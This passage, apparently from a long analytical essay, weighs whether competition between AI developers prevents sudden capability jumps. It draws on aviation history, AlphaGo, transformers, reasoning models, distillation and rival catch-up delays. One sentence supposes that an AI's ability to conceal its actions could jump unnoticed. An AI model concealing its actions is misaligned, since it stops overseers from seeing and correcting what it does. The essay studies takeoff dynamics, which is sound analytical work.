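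Rivals may also slow the loop by dividing the world's computers between them. In the model above, a company with a quarter of the computers has a quarter as many AI researchers as it would with all of them, so if λ is 0.5, its research goes half as fast. Four companies that keep their results secret will also make many of the same discoveries four times. If they publish or copy each other's results, much of this loss disappears, and the loop runs across the whole industry rather than inside one company.

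Faster self-improvement makes any lead more valuable. The Forethought paper warns that it would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In Christiano's series, a company three months ahead of its rival does research 1.25 times as fast as the rival once its own research has doubled in speed, 2 times as fast after an eightfold speedup, and 5 times as fast after a 32-fold speedup. If research speed instead doubled steadily every 12 months, the same lead would never make the leader more than 1.2 times as fast.

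This gives companies a reason not to slow down alone. The paper lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, such as a limit on how much capability may rise each month or a compulsory pause at certain levels. A company that adopted one alone would lose more ground to its competitors the faster the loop was running, so competition makes it harder to use whatever warning a slow start provides.

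Copying could keep rivals level with the leader only if it speeds up along with the research. Once research speed doubles every month, a rival three months behind works at an eighth of the leader's speed, while one that copies each advance within two weeks works at about 70% of the leader's speed.

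## The Wright Flyer and AlphaGo

Competition limits a leader's advantage only if other groups are already working on the winning approach. Christiano expects that they will be in the case of powerful AI, but Yudkowsky doubts it. Two of Yudkowsky's examples are the aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016.

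### Fifty times the money

In 1898 Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, got $50,000 from the War Department to build a flying machine that could carry a person, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. In a letter reproduced in *Manned Flight Attempts*, he estimated that construction would cost no more than that, offered to work for free, and agreed to keep the project private until it succeeded. Financial History (2017) reports that he spent the money and then used funds that Alexander Graham Bell and another donor had given the Smithsonian. The same article puts the Wright brothers' total spending at less than $1,000, while an opinion piece, Job Creators Network's *Another Failed ‘Government Investment’*, puts it at $2,000. Both figures presumably leave out years of the brothers' labour, but Langley had at least 25 times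 as much cash.

Langley's machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again on 8 December. By then he had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years and had flown large powered models, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nine days after the second crash, the Wrights made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, about ten miles an hour over the ground against a strong wind.

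Part of the brothers' advantage was better numbers. Designers of the time estimated lift with an equation:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here *k* describes how hard moving air presses on a flat plate, and the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted, according to NASA, and they came to suspect the data. They settled on 0.0033 for *k*, and NASA gives the modern figure as 0.00326. This correction lowers the predicted lift to 66% of its old value, which explains only part of the shortfall. The glider still produced only half the lift that the corrected equation predicted.

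To find the rest, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, according to NPS History. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes tests on 38 wing shapes at 45 angles each, or about 1,700 combinations. The brothers had borrowed their lift tables from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. They found that his tables were largely right for his own wings but that the wings' curve was inefficient, so they designed a better one.

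This fits Thiel's idea of a secret well. The error in *k* affected everyone who used the standard value, and finding it took patience and a homemade instrument, not a lot of money. Langley's machine also had such primitive controls that its pilot could do little to fly it, while the Wrights had been learning to fly on gliders since 1900. Langley was a close rival in the timing of his attempts, but his method was very different, and spending another $50,000 on the same design probably would not have helped him.

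The Wright brothers' own progress was smoother. In 1901 their gliders flew up to 300 feet at a time, further than the first powered flight in 1903. Yudkowsky is right that nobody had built an aeroplane that flew 80% slower, but someone who had visited Kitty Hawk every year would have been much less surprised by the powered flight than someone who had only read about Langley.

### An invention worth little at first

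Christiano says that few people tried to build the first aeroplane because it was worth so little. It had to improve enormously before it mattered, and as it improved, flight became an industry. Lancaster (2026) writes in *The Wright Brothers built this plane* that the Wright brothers needed another two years, with crashes and technical glitches, to build a practical aeroplane. In May 1908 reporters were still creeping through the dunes near Kitty Hawk to watch them. Alcock and Brown did not fly across the Atlantic until 1919.

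Christiano's view rests on two beliefs about technology in general, that it usually takes a lot of work to make anything valuable and that more people work on a thing when the returns are bigger. Either belief makes it unlikely that a small team will suddenly produce something of enormous value. The money spent on flight fits the second belief. Langley's grant was worth roughly $2 million in today's money, less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. That was much more than the Wrights had, but very little for a government that thought it was buying an important weapon.

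The history of flight supports Christiano here, since sixteen years passed between Kitty Hawk and the first flight across the Atlantic, but the gap between the first AI that works and the first that matters could be much shorter. AI developers can often improve a promising system a great deal by adding processors, whereas nobody could have made the Flyer a hundred times more capable by fitting a hundred engines. One commenter on the debate also pointed out that software takes less work to get from an idea to a working version. Much of that work goes into making a program pleasant to use and integrating it with other software, and a dangerous AI needs neither.

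### Why nobody else might be looking

Thiel argues that people innovate only if they believe there are still important facts to find. Yudkowsky thinks the competition argument assumes a world with no such facts left, in which every profitable line of research already has several investors. In that world, he says, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19, because somebody would have worked out how much a fast vaccine would be worth.

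He makes a similar point about financial markets. In September 2021, share prices dipped over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, several weeks after he had started reading about them. Many traders can buy and sell shares, and they profit by acting early. If even they react late, he sees no reason to expect companies to invest early in every promising kind of AI.

This example is weaker than the vaccine one. Christiano noted that the market had drifted down 2.5% over the two weeks before it fell another 1.5%. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise, but said he had wider swings in mind. Recognizing a bad debt a few weeks late is also very different from overlooking a route to general AI for years.

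Some secrets last because they are hard to prove. Another commenter observed that a person who knew heavier-than-air flight was possible could prove it only by building an aeroplane, which was most of the work of inventing one. AI researchers can usually test an idea on a small model and show colleagues the result, but this doesn't work for an idea that is useful only at a very large scale.

Yudkowsky also thinks leaders in general have few close rivals. He says Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, even though there are billions of people with brains of much the same design. AI projects are far fewer and differ more from each other, so he expects wider gaps between them. When Ngo asked for a source on Jobs, it emerged that Yudkowsky was relying on what an acquaintance had told him. Christiano replied that past progress in AI and other technologies resembles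 future AI progress much more than the talents of chief executives do. His reply is convincing because a company can copy a technique once it knows about it, but not a person's taste.

### How far ahead AlphaGo was

Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980, according to figures Christiano cited. A stone is the gap in skill that the weaker player can close by starting with one extra stone on the board. By 2012 the best programs had reached the level of a strong amateur. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger still and learned entirely by playing against itself.

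Elo ratings make these versions easier to compare. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of their games. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. The final column below extends the old trend from 2012.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Processors used during play | Years ahead of trend |
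|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 2012 | about 2,000 | | 0 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | 3 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 11 |

Christiano subtracted at least two years from the last figure because AlphaGo Zero ran on better hardware than the 2012 program. He also thought the ratings were somewhat inflated, since they came partly from matches between versions of the same program. A 3,200-point gap implies that the older program would win one game in a hundred million, which nobody can check by playing. With these adjustments he arrived at seven to nine years, but he said his overall best guess was probably ten.

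That is a large concession. A few days earlier, Christiano had described the jump as "more like a few years". AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as at least a moderate discontinuity. Its survey did not include Go, but Christiano's revised estimate would have put AlphaGo right at that threshold.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui shocked people most, although it was the closest to the trend. It was four or five stones better than the best program of 2012, about what four more years at the old pace would have brought, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra hardware. Yudkowsky said most of his surprise came from that match, and that AlphaGo Zero was a milder shock although it may have been the larger achievement. People seem to have reacted to a program beating a professional for the first time, which is easy to notice but need not happen when progress is fastest.

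Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen in hindsight to measure Go strength in stones because that made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But a trend is little use as a warning if nobody acts on it. Yudkowsky recalled skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo only about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and he doubted that anyone in AI had announced a year beforehand that programs were about to beat top professionals.

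### Who was trying to win at Go

Before DeepMind, individual programmers had set the records in Go. Christiano said that large laboratories "pull an AlphaGo" when they take over from such programmers. He expects neglected problems to be easier to make progress on, so a jump in Go did not surprise him much. He would estimate the size of the jump by working out how progress depends on spending, then asking what happens when a large team replaces one programmer.

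Yudkowsky replied that companies were already investing billions in better software, but this had not prevented AlphaGo. Software includes many kinds of programs, and although several small groups were building game-playing programs for prestige, he said no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He thinks general AI could also arrive as an odd prototype outside the main work of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano answered that overall spending on software doesn't show how hard anyone is trying to win at Go.

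Chess offers a rough test of Christiano's claim about neglected problems, because programmers had put far more work into chess than into Go. In December 2017 DeepMind adapted its Go method to chess with few changes and played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. DeepMind's program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In Go, the more neglected game, DeepMind gained more than 3,000 points the same year, about thirty times as much.

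The comparison isn't entirely fair. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps rating gaps small, and critics objected to the conditions Stockfish had to play under. Neural networks may also suit Go better, since older programs were poor at judging Go positions. Still, the difference is very large and in the direction Christiano's view predicts.

Yudkowsky's example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder for Christiano to answer. Many academic groups had worked on the problem for decades. Yudkowsky says the program performed far better than they expected, even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. Christiano said he had no idea how large the research community was or what the program was good for, and guessed that its value was pretty small. His answer is honest, but it is a weak defence because anyone can call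 a problem neglected after a jump has happened.

### Where a field ends

In 2022, in the comments on a later round of the debate, a reader turned this into a general objection. Hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but flight was a fairly crowded field because many people were building balloons and airships. Whether the brothers' success counts against the competition argument therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field. Similarly, if a small group built an extremely powerful AI system using a new method called Technology X, a defender of the argument could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. If defenders can always define the field as the winner's own method, every breakthrough will come from an uncrowded field, and nothing could count against the argument.

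Christiano answered by defining a field by its goal. He said that if a goal is obviously valuable, many people will work towards it by many different routes, and most progress will be gradual. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. "Happens sometimes but it's a minority of progress," he wrote. On this definition, Technology X would be evidence against his view. He added that the reader's argument applies just as well to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if it were right, the history of technology should be full of such leaps.

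Another commenter judged that 12 of 50 technologies, including aviation, had plausibly gone through a big discontinuity. Shah thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a technology's history, but he put the chance for AI much lower. One reason for a lower estimate is that a jump could come at any point in AI's development, not necessarily when AI becomes general.

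The list also shows why it helps to draw the boundary around the goal. It includes the transistor as a possible big discontinuity, mainly because of a new type that appeared in 1959 and later made modern chips possible. A reply cited estimates by the economist William Nordhaus in which the number of computations a dollar could buy kept improving at practically the same rate, so the new transistor produced no sudden gain in what buyers wanted.

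Horses are a harder case, because people had bred them for speed for thousands of years, and an investor who studied only horse-breeding would have had no warning of the car. Christiano said that cars replaced horses slowly, after a long series of bad cars. In his view, a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people invest heavily in it before it catches up, so anyone watching both can roughly predict when the new one will overtake. A critic replied that bad early versions attract little money, which leaves more room for sudden improvement once people take notice. Christiano's account works best where investors are already looking for the next approach, which is truer of AI companies today than it was of horse breeders.

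A similar answer applies to the objection that startups often beat large companies, which suggests that large companies overlook good opportunities. Most startups fail, so one commenter suggested looking at their average return. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be missing something. If they earned 10%, the successes would be roughly what one expects from taking risks. The reader who raised the objection was not satisfied, because progress can be smooth on average and still very uneven in practice. That is correct, and it matters for AI because a single project could have an outsized effect. Christiano himself put the probability of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20%.

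Anthropic began in 2021 and its expected valuation is already about $2 trillion, so a new company can evidently reach $1 trillion in about five years. Another participant in the discussion had offered the reassurance that no startup had done this in less than a decade. Anthropic did, however, grow in full view of its rivals and with a great deal of outside investment.

### A boundary fixed in advance

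Christiano's boundary is better than one based on the winning method, but people can still argue afterwards about what counts as "a task people care a lot about". For a fair test, people would have to write down the task and the metric before they know who will win, and count every group trying to improve that metric by any method.

They also need a rule for how much effort is enough. One possible rule is to call a task neglected if any existing organisation could, within a year, spend ten times as much on it as the current leader does, and contested otherwise. The competition argument does not apply to neglected tasks. On a contested task, a jump of more than ten years counts against the argument, even if the winner used a method that nobody else had tried. The factor of ten is the gap in spending in Yudkowsky's own example of a secret.

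| Task | Largest effort at the time | Could anyone have spent ten times as much? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight with a pilot, 1902 | Langley's $50,000, over several years | Yes, the War Department could have | Neglected |
| Beating professionals at Go, 2013 | Mostly individual programmers | Yes, Google could have | Neglected |
| General-purpose AI, 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Almost certainly not | Contested |

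By this rule, neither the Flyer nor AlphaGo refutes the competition argument, and both are poor guides to an industry as heavily funded as AI is now. They do support Yudkowsky's claim that inventors often succeed where few others are trying. The first nuclear reactor, another of his examples, is probably a similar case, because almost nobody had been trying to build one a few years earlier.

Spending may be the wrong measure of how contested a field is, however. Yudkowsky says that a project's core research team often does not scale well past 50 people. If so, a company with $1 billion and the right 50 people could match one with $10 billion. Counting researchers, or the computing power they have for experiments, would partly address this problem.

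Secrecy is a bigger problem. Christiano acknowledged that when something in AI seems to appear suddenly, it mostly comes from a project that had been kept private for a while. Such a team might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders see a jump even though the team saw steady improvement. He thought this was becoming rarer. But outsiders can apply the rule only if developers disclose roughly what they are spending on each task, and a company with a promising secret project has strong reasons not to disclose that.

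The rule also has to apply to each ability separately. Companies hardly compete to make AIs better at concealing their actions, so that skill could jump while general-purpose AI stayed on trend. But if a small team overtook every frontier developer at general-purpose work next year, using a method they had all ignored, nobody could defend the competition argument by saying that few people had been working on that method.

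## Transformers and reasoning models

Few people were trying to build an aeroplane in 1902 or to beat Go professionals in 2013, so neither success shows what one idea can do in a crowded field. Language models are a better test, because by 2024 several companies were spending billions of dollars a year on them. Two ideas stand out in their history. One is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The other is training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024.

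### What the two ideas changed

Before the transformer, the usual network for handling text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Anything important at the start of a long passage has to survive hundreds of updates to that summary. The network also can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so extra processors help little. A transformer compares each word directly with the earlier ones and gives more weight to the ones that matter. In training it can do this for every word of a passage at once, so developers can spread the work over thousands of processors.

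Researchers often measure the value of such an idea by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models of both kinds to predict text.

| Where they compared the two designs | Extra computing an LSTM would need |
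|---|---|
| Small models, easier target | 7.9 times |
| Small models, harder target | 29 times |
| Extrapolated to the computing levels of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Extrapolated to the computing levels of 2023, with an early transformer recipe | 352 times |

Google published the transformer design, so rivals could use it as soon as they recognized its value. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it about a year after Google's paper.

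Reasoning training starts with a finished language model. The developer gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it write out many attempts, and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model learns to work in steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, and it can spend longer on harder questions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gain from reasoning in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It looked at how the scores of OpenAI's earlier models rose with training compute, then used that trend to calculate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred.

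Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute that went into the model. This appears to have improved the model as much as adding eight times the original compute would have, a return of at least 40 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's rule of thumb about returns on research. The true return was lower, since this figure leaves out the experiments that led to o1 and the compute used to run the model. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, it wrote 10 to 20 times as much text, and about half of its gain came from this extra reasoning rather than the training.

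The gain was also uneven. In competitive programming, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human contestants, while o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of o1, ranked at the 62nd. But about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction.

### A jump of a year or two

Neither idea comes close to the ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' survey when measured in years of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 1.6 years of growth, and a 77-fold gain about three. A ten-year jump would require a gain of more than a millionfold.

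Test scores give a similar figure for o1. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's published data, the best model of June 2024 scored 130.0, and models without reasoning training were gaining six points a year. In September, o1-mini, a smaller sibling of o1-preview, scored 136.6, about ten months ahead of that pace. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, about 19 months ahead.

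One idea produced a jump, though a small one by historical standards, in a field with many rich competitors. The transformer is weaker evidence that this can happen, because in 2017 any large technology company could easily have spent ten times as much on language models as the leader did.

### How quickly rivals caught up

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 was the first model from another company to pass o1-preview on Epoch AI's index, scoring 139.7 against 135.8. It was still behind the full version of o1, which Google overtook in March.

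In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured the delay differently. They chose the benchmarks that mattered most in each period and recorded when an open model, one that anybody can download, first matched an early leader on them.

| Leading model | Rival that matched it | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Epoch AI |
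| o1, December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.4 months | Epoch AI |
| o1, from its preview in September 2024 | Revised R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

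The answer depends on which tests are used. On Epoch AI's index, for example, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5.2. But both methods give delays of months for an advance that many people in technology considered historic.

Rivals caught up so fast partly because they were already close to the same idea, which was not a secret in Thiel's sense. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer.

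Another reason is that the idea had only just become usable. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that reasoning training works only if the model sometimes succeeds already, since otherwise there is nothing to strengthen. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly contain no success, and the model learns nothing. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will contain about ten successes to learn from. A steady improvement in ordinary language models can therefore make reasoning training start to work quite abruptly, much as Yudkowsky and Ngo would expect. But the leading companies' language models were improving together, so several reached this point at about the same time.

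Knowing that a result is possible also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite little public information about how DeepMind had built it.

Some of the catching up was more direct, through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models. They said DeepSeek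 had targeted these models' reasoning abilities since at least 2024 to train R1 and another model, V3.

If the agencies are right, R1's four months partly measure how fast a company can copy, not only how close it was to finding the idea alone. The competition argument depends on how many groups are searching independently. A company that learns from the leader's answers can shorten the leader's advantage, but it can't find the idea first. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from American companies. A larger derived share means fewer independent searchers.

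R1 was probably more than a copy, though. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can give a model broad reasoning ability, because the model typically also has to learn through large-scale trial and error of its own. DeepSeek also published its training method, and other companies built on it.

### Citations as a test of lumpiness

One or two large ideas do not make a whole field lumpy. Hanson's most concrete evidence that AI is not unusually lumpy comes from citation data. He reasons that larger advances should attract more citations, so a few papers in a lumpy field should have an exceptional share. But when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most disciplines have nearly the same distribution.

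In his interview with AI Impacts, he adds that a big insight usually needs many smaller ones before it works, which spreads out its effect. He gives the example of locomotives. Their best performance rose unevenly from about 1800, but the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks computing had produced similar ones for seventy years.

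Older research on software supports the same conclusion. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a 2013 review by Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly over the years. Grace also warned that people tend to measure the areas that are improving fastest.

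Hanson has said he would change his mind if citations in recent machine learning turned out to be much more concentrated than in other fields. He would also take notice of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He says one big advance should not change anyone's view much, just as one big earthquake hardly changes what we know about earthquakes in general, but two in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer and reasoning training came seven years apart, so they hardly count as two in a row.

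Hanson himself raised a problem with the test. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it transformed the field or improved it slightly, and every field would have the same citation curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but it would also be surprising if progress were equally lumpy in medicine, mathematics and machine learning. Since the same curve fits almost every discipline, it may reflect how academics cite each other more than how their subjects advance.

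Company secrets are a further problem, because nobody can cite an unpublished method. OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found evidence that private know-how affects performance. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 14 to 18% of the difference in scores to the company that made the model, as distinct from compute or progress shared across the field. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

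Their results give less support to the idea that a secret could put one company far ahead of the rest. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the best models had grown about 5,000-fold, which outweighed any company's private advantage. But the data stop six months after o1-preview, and the method assigns each company one fixed level of efficiency, so a sudden discovery by one company would barely show up in the results.

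### Two ideas or thousands

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the effects of ideas, whereas citations measure the attention ideas get. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. This looks like the result of a steady stream of discoveries.

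Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one part with an older version, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same result. They repeated this for several well-known improvements. Most reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from the switch from LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so their actual combined gain was only a factor of 7.9.

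They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million adjustable numbers, to see whether any of the gains grew with scale. The refinements made to transformers after 2017 helped about equally at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got larger. A calculation suggested that one other improvement also matters more at large scale. This improvement came from a 2022 DeepMind paper, which corrected developers' practice of making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

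| Source of the gain, at the computing levels of 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the transformer accounts for 72% of this progress and the first two rows together for 88%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms improve through long periods of refinement separated by rare large changes. The gain also depends greatly on who is using the algorithms. For somebody training very small models, the whole gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of better hardware.

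The transformer fits Ngo's suspicion that an overlooked idea becomes more valuable as computers improve. If researchers had missed it in 2017 and kept enlarging LSTMs, discovering it in 2023 would have been several times as valuable as it was in 2017.

The figures for large models depend heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments used models with about 100,000 times less compute than those to which the results are applied. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the growth of the transformer's advantage by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent ideas still accounted for most of the gain. But the earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total, and they did not test better training data.

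Most of the small steps may have been improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. At the largest scale they tried, better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The text improved because people collected far more of it and built better filters, which is the kind of gradual engineering Hanson has in mind.

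The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and stop before reasoning training, so they measured a period between two large ideas. They found that many refinements to model design together produced a modest gain in that period, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also think their measure misses one benefit of the refinements. Larger models tend to break down in training or run out of memory, and much of the design work went into preventing this. The transformer could not have produced its later gains without that work, as Hanson would have predicted.

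It is also unclear whether large ideas are scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms have favoured large models, but suggests that developers may have found such algorithms because they were adding computers. If their supply of computers had stayed fixed, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

### Smooth curves from a few big ideas

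Christiano often points to smooth graphs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that a graph can be smooth even if a few large ideas are responsible for most of the progress, because of how researchers behave. His example is ImageNet, a test in which programs name the object in a photograph. Later networks would perform much worse without batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Yet the paper that introduced it cut the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

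Greenblatt argues that a paper needs to beat the record, and once it does, its authors have little reason to keep tuning. Other groups then adopt the technique and use it to set the next few records, so one large idea shows up on the graph as a series of small improvements. He allows for exceptions when beating the record by a wide margin is easy. He also warns that future AI developers may have different incentives, in which case the same kind of idea could produce a visible jump.

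Increasing scale can smooth a graph in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The smooth trend in this example comes from steady spending on computers, since nobody discovers anything after the first year.

A commenter replied to Greenblatt that the incentives will be much the same just before general AI. The commenter said many people will be working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology, on whatever measure they care about, so progress will be gradual, as it was on ImageNet. The release of o1 fits this prediction. OpenAI put out a preview, a second version three months later, and o3 in April 2025, each much better than the last.

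But the reply assumes that developers publish what they have. An academic who stops at a new record leaves the rest of the gain for others to achieve in public, whereas a company can release just enough to lead the market and use the rest internally. Its releases would improve smoothly while its best private model improved in jumps, and a danger that begins inside the company would depend on the private model. A second commenter objected more simply that filling in the curve after each big idea doesn't make the last idea before general AI a small one.

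### What competition can and cannot smooth

An idea can bring abrupt change in three ways: it can have a large effect on first use, yield large gains once developers scale it up, or remain exclusive to one developer for a long time. Competition affects some of these much more than others.

Competition has some influence on the first effect. With so many companies looking for an advantage, somebody tried reasoning training almost as soon as language models were good enough for it. If everyone had waited until 2026, the first reasoning model would have started from a far better language model, and the change would have been more startling. Competition has less influence on ideas that look unimpressive in small trials. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. Only a developer with an enormous number of computers could discover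 one, so even among hundreds of companies, only three or four might really be searching.

How much an idea yields at scale depends on the idea and on the available computers, and rivals cannot change the first of these. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a formula for an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

*T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. A company with *A* and *T* both at 10 has a capability of 100. If its researchers raise *A* to 1,000 overnight, its capability does not change at first, because it lacks the computers to use the new method. Its capability rises gradually as it buys more computers. This is reassuring about sudden discoveries, including any that AI might make.

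The same formula is much less reassuring when a company already has the computers. If *T* is 1,000 and *A* is 10, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 multiplies capability by a hundred as soon as the company can train a new model. Competition has pushed developers to buy computers very quickly. If their present methods use those computers poorly, the next large idea could have a much bigger immediate effect than the transformer, which arrived when nobody had the computers to exploit it fully.

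Competition mainly limits how long one developer can keep an idea to itself, but estimates of how quickly others catch up differ. Open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Epoch AI later estimated an average lag of four months from January 2026 onward. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models catch up in about half the time in each new era than in the last, but *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since R1.

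Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In that last analysis, the estimated delay is four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Companies can train their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general capability.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, estimates that it halves every two months. On that estimate, a rival four months behind needs only a quarter as much compute as the leader did. This spreads old abilities widely, but the rival still trails a leader that has improved in the meantime.

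All these delays are measured from one public release to another, so they understate the leader's advantage. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A competitor that matched such a model four months after its release would be about eleven months behind. Distillation cannot begin until the competitor has access to the model, and Epoch AI notes that frontier developers could keep their most powerful models private or offer them only to selected customers. Rivals would then lose one of their fastest ways of catching up.

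## General test scores and hacking ability in 2026

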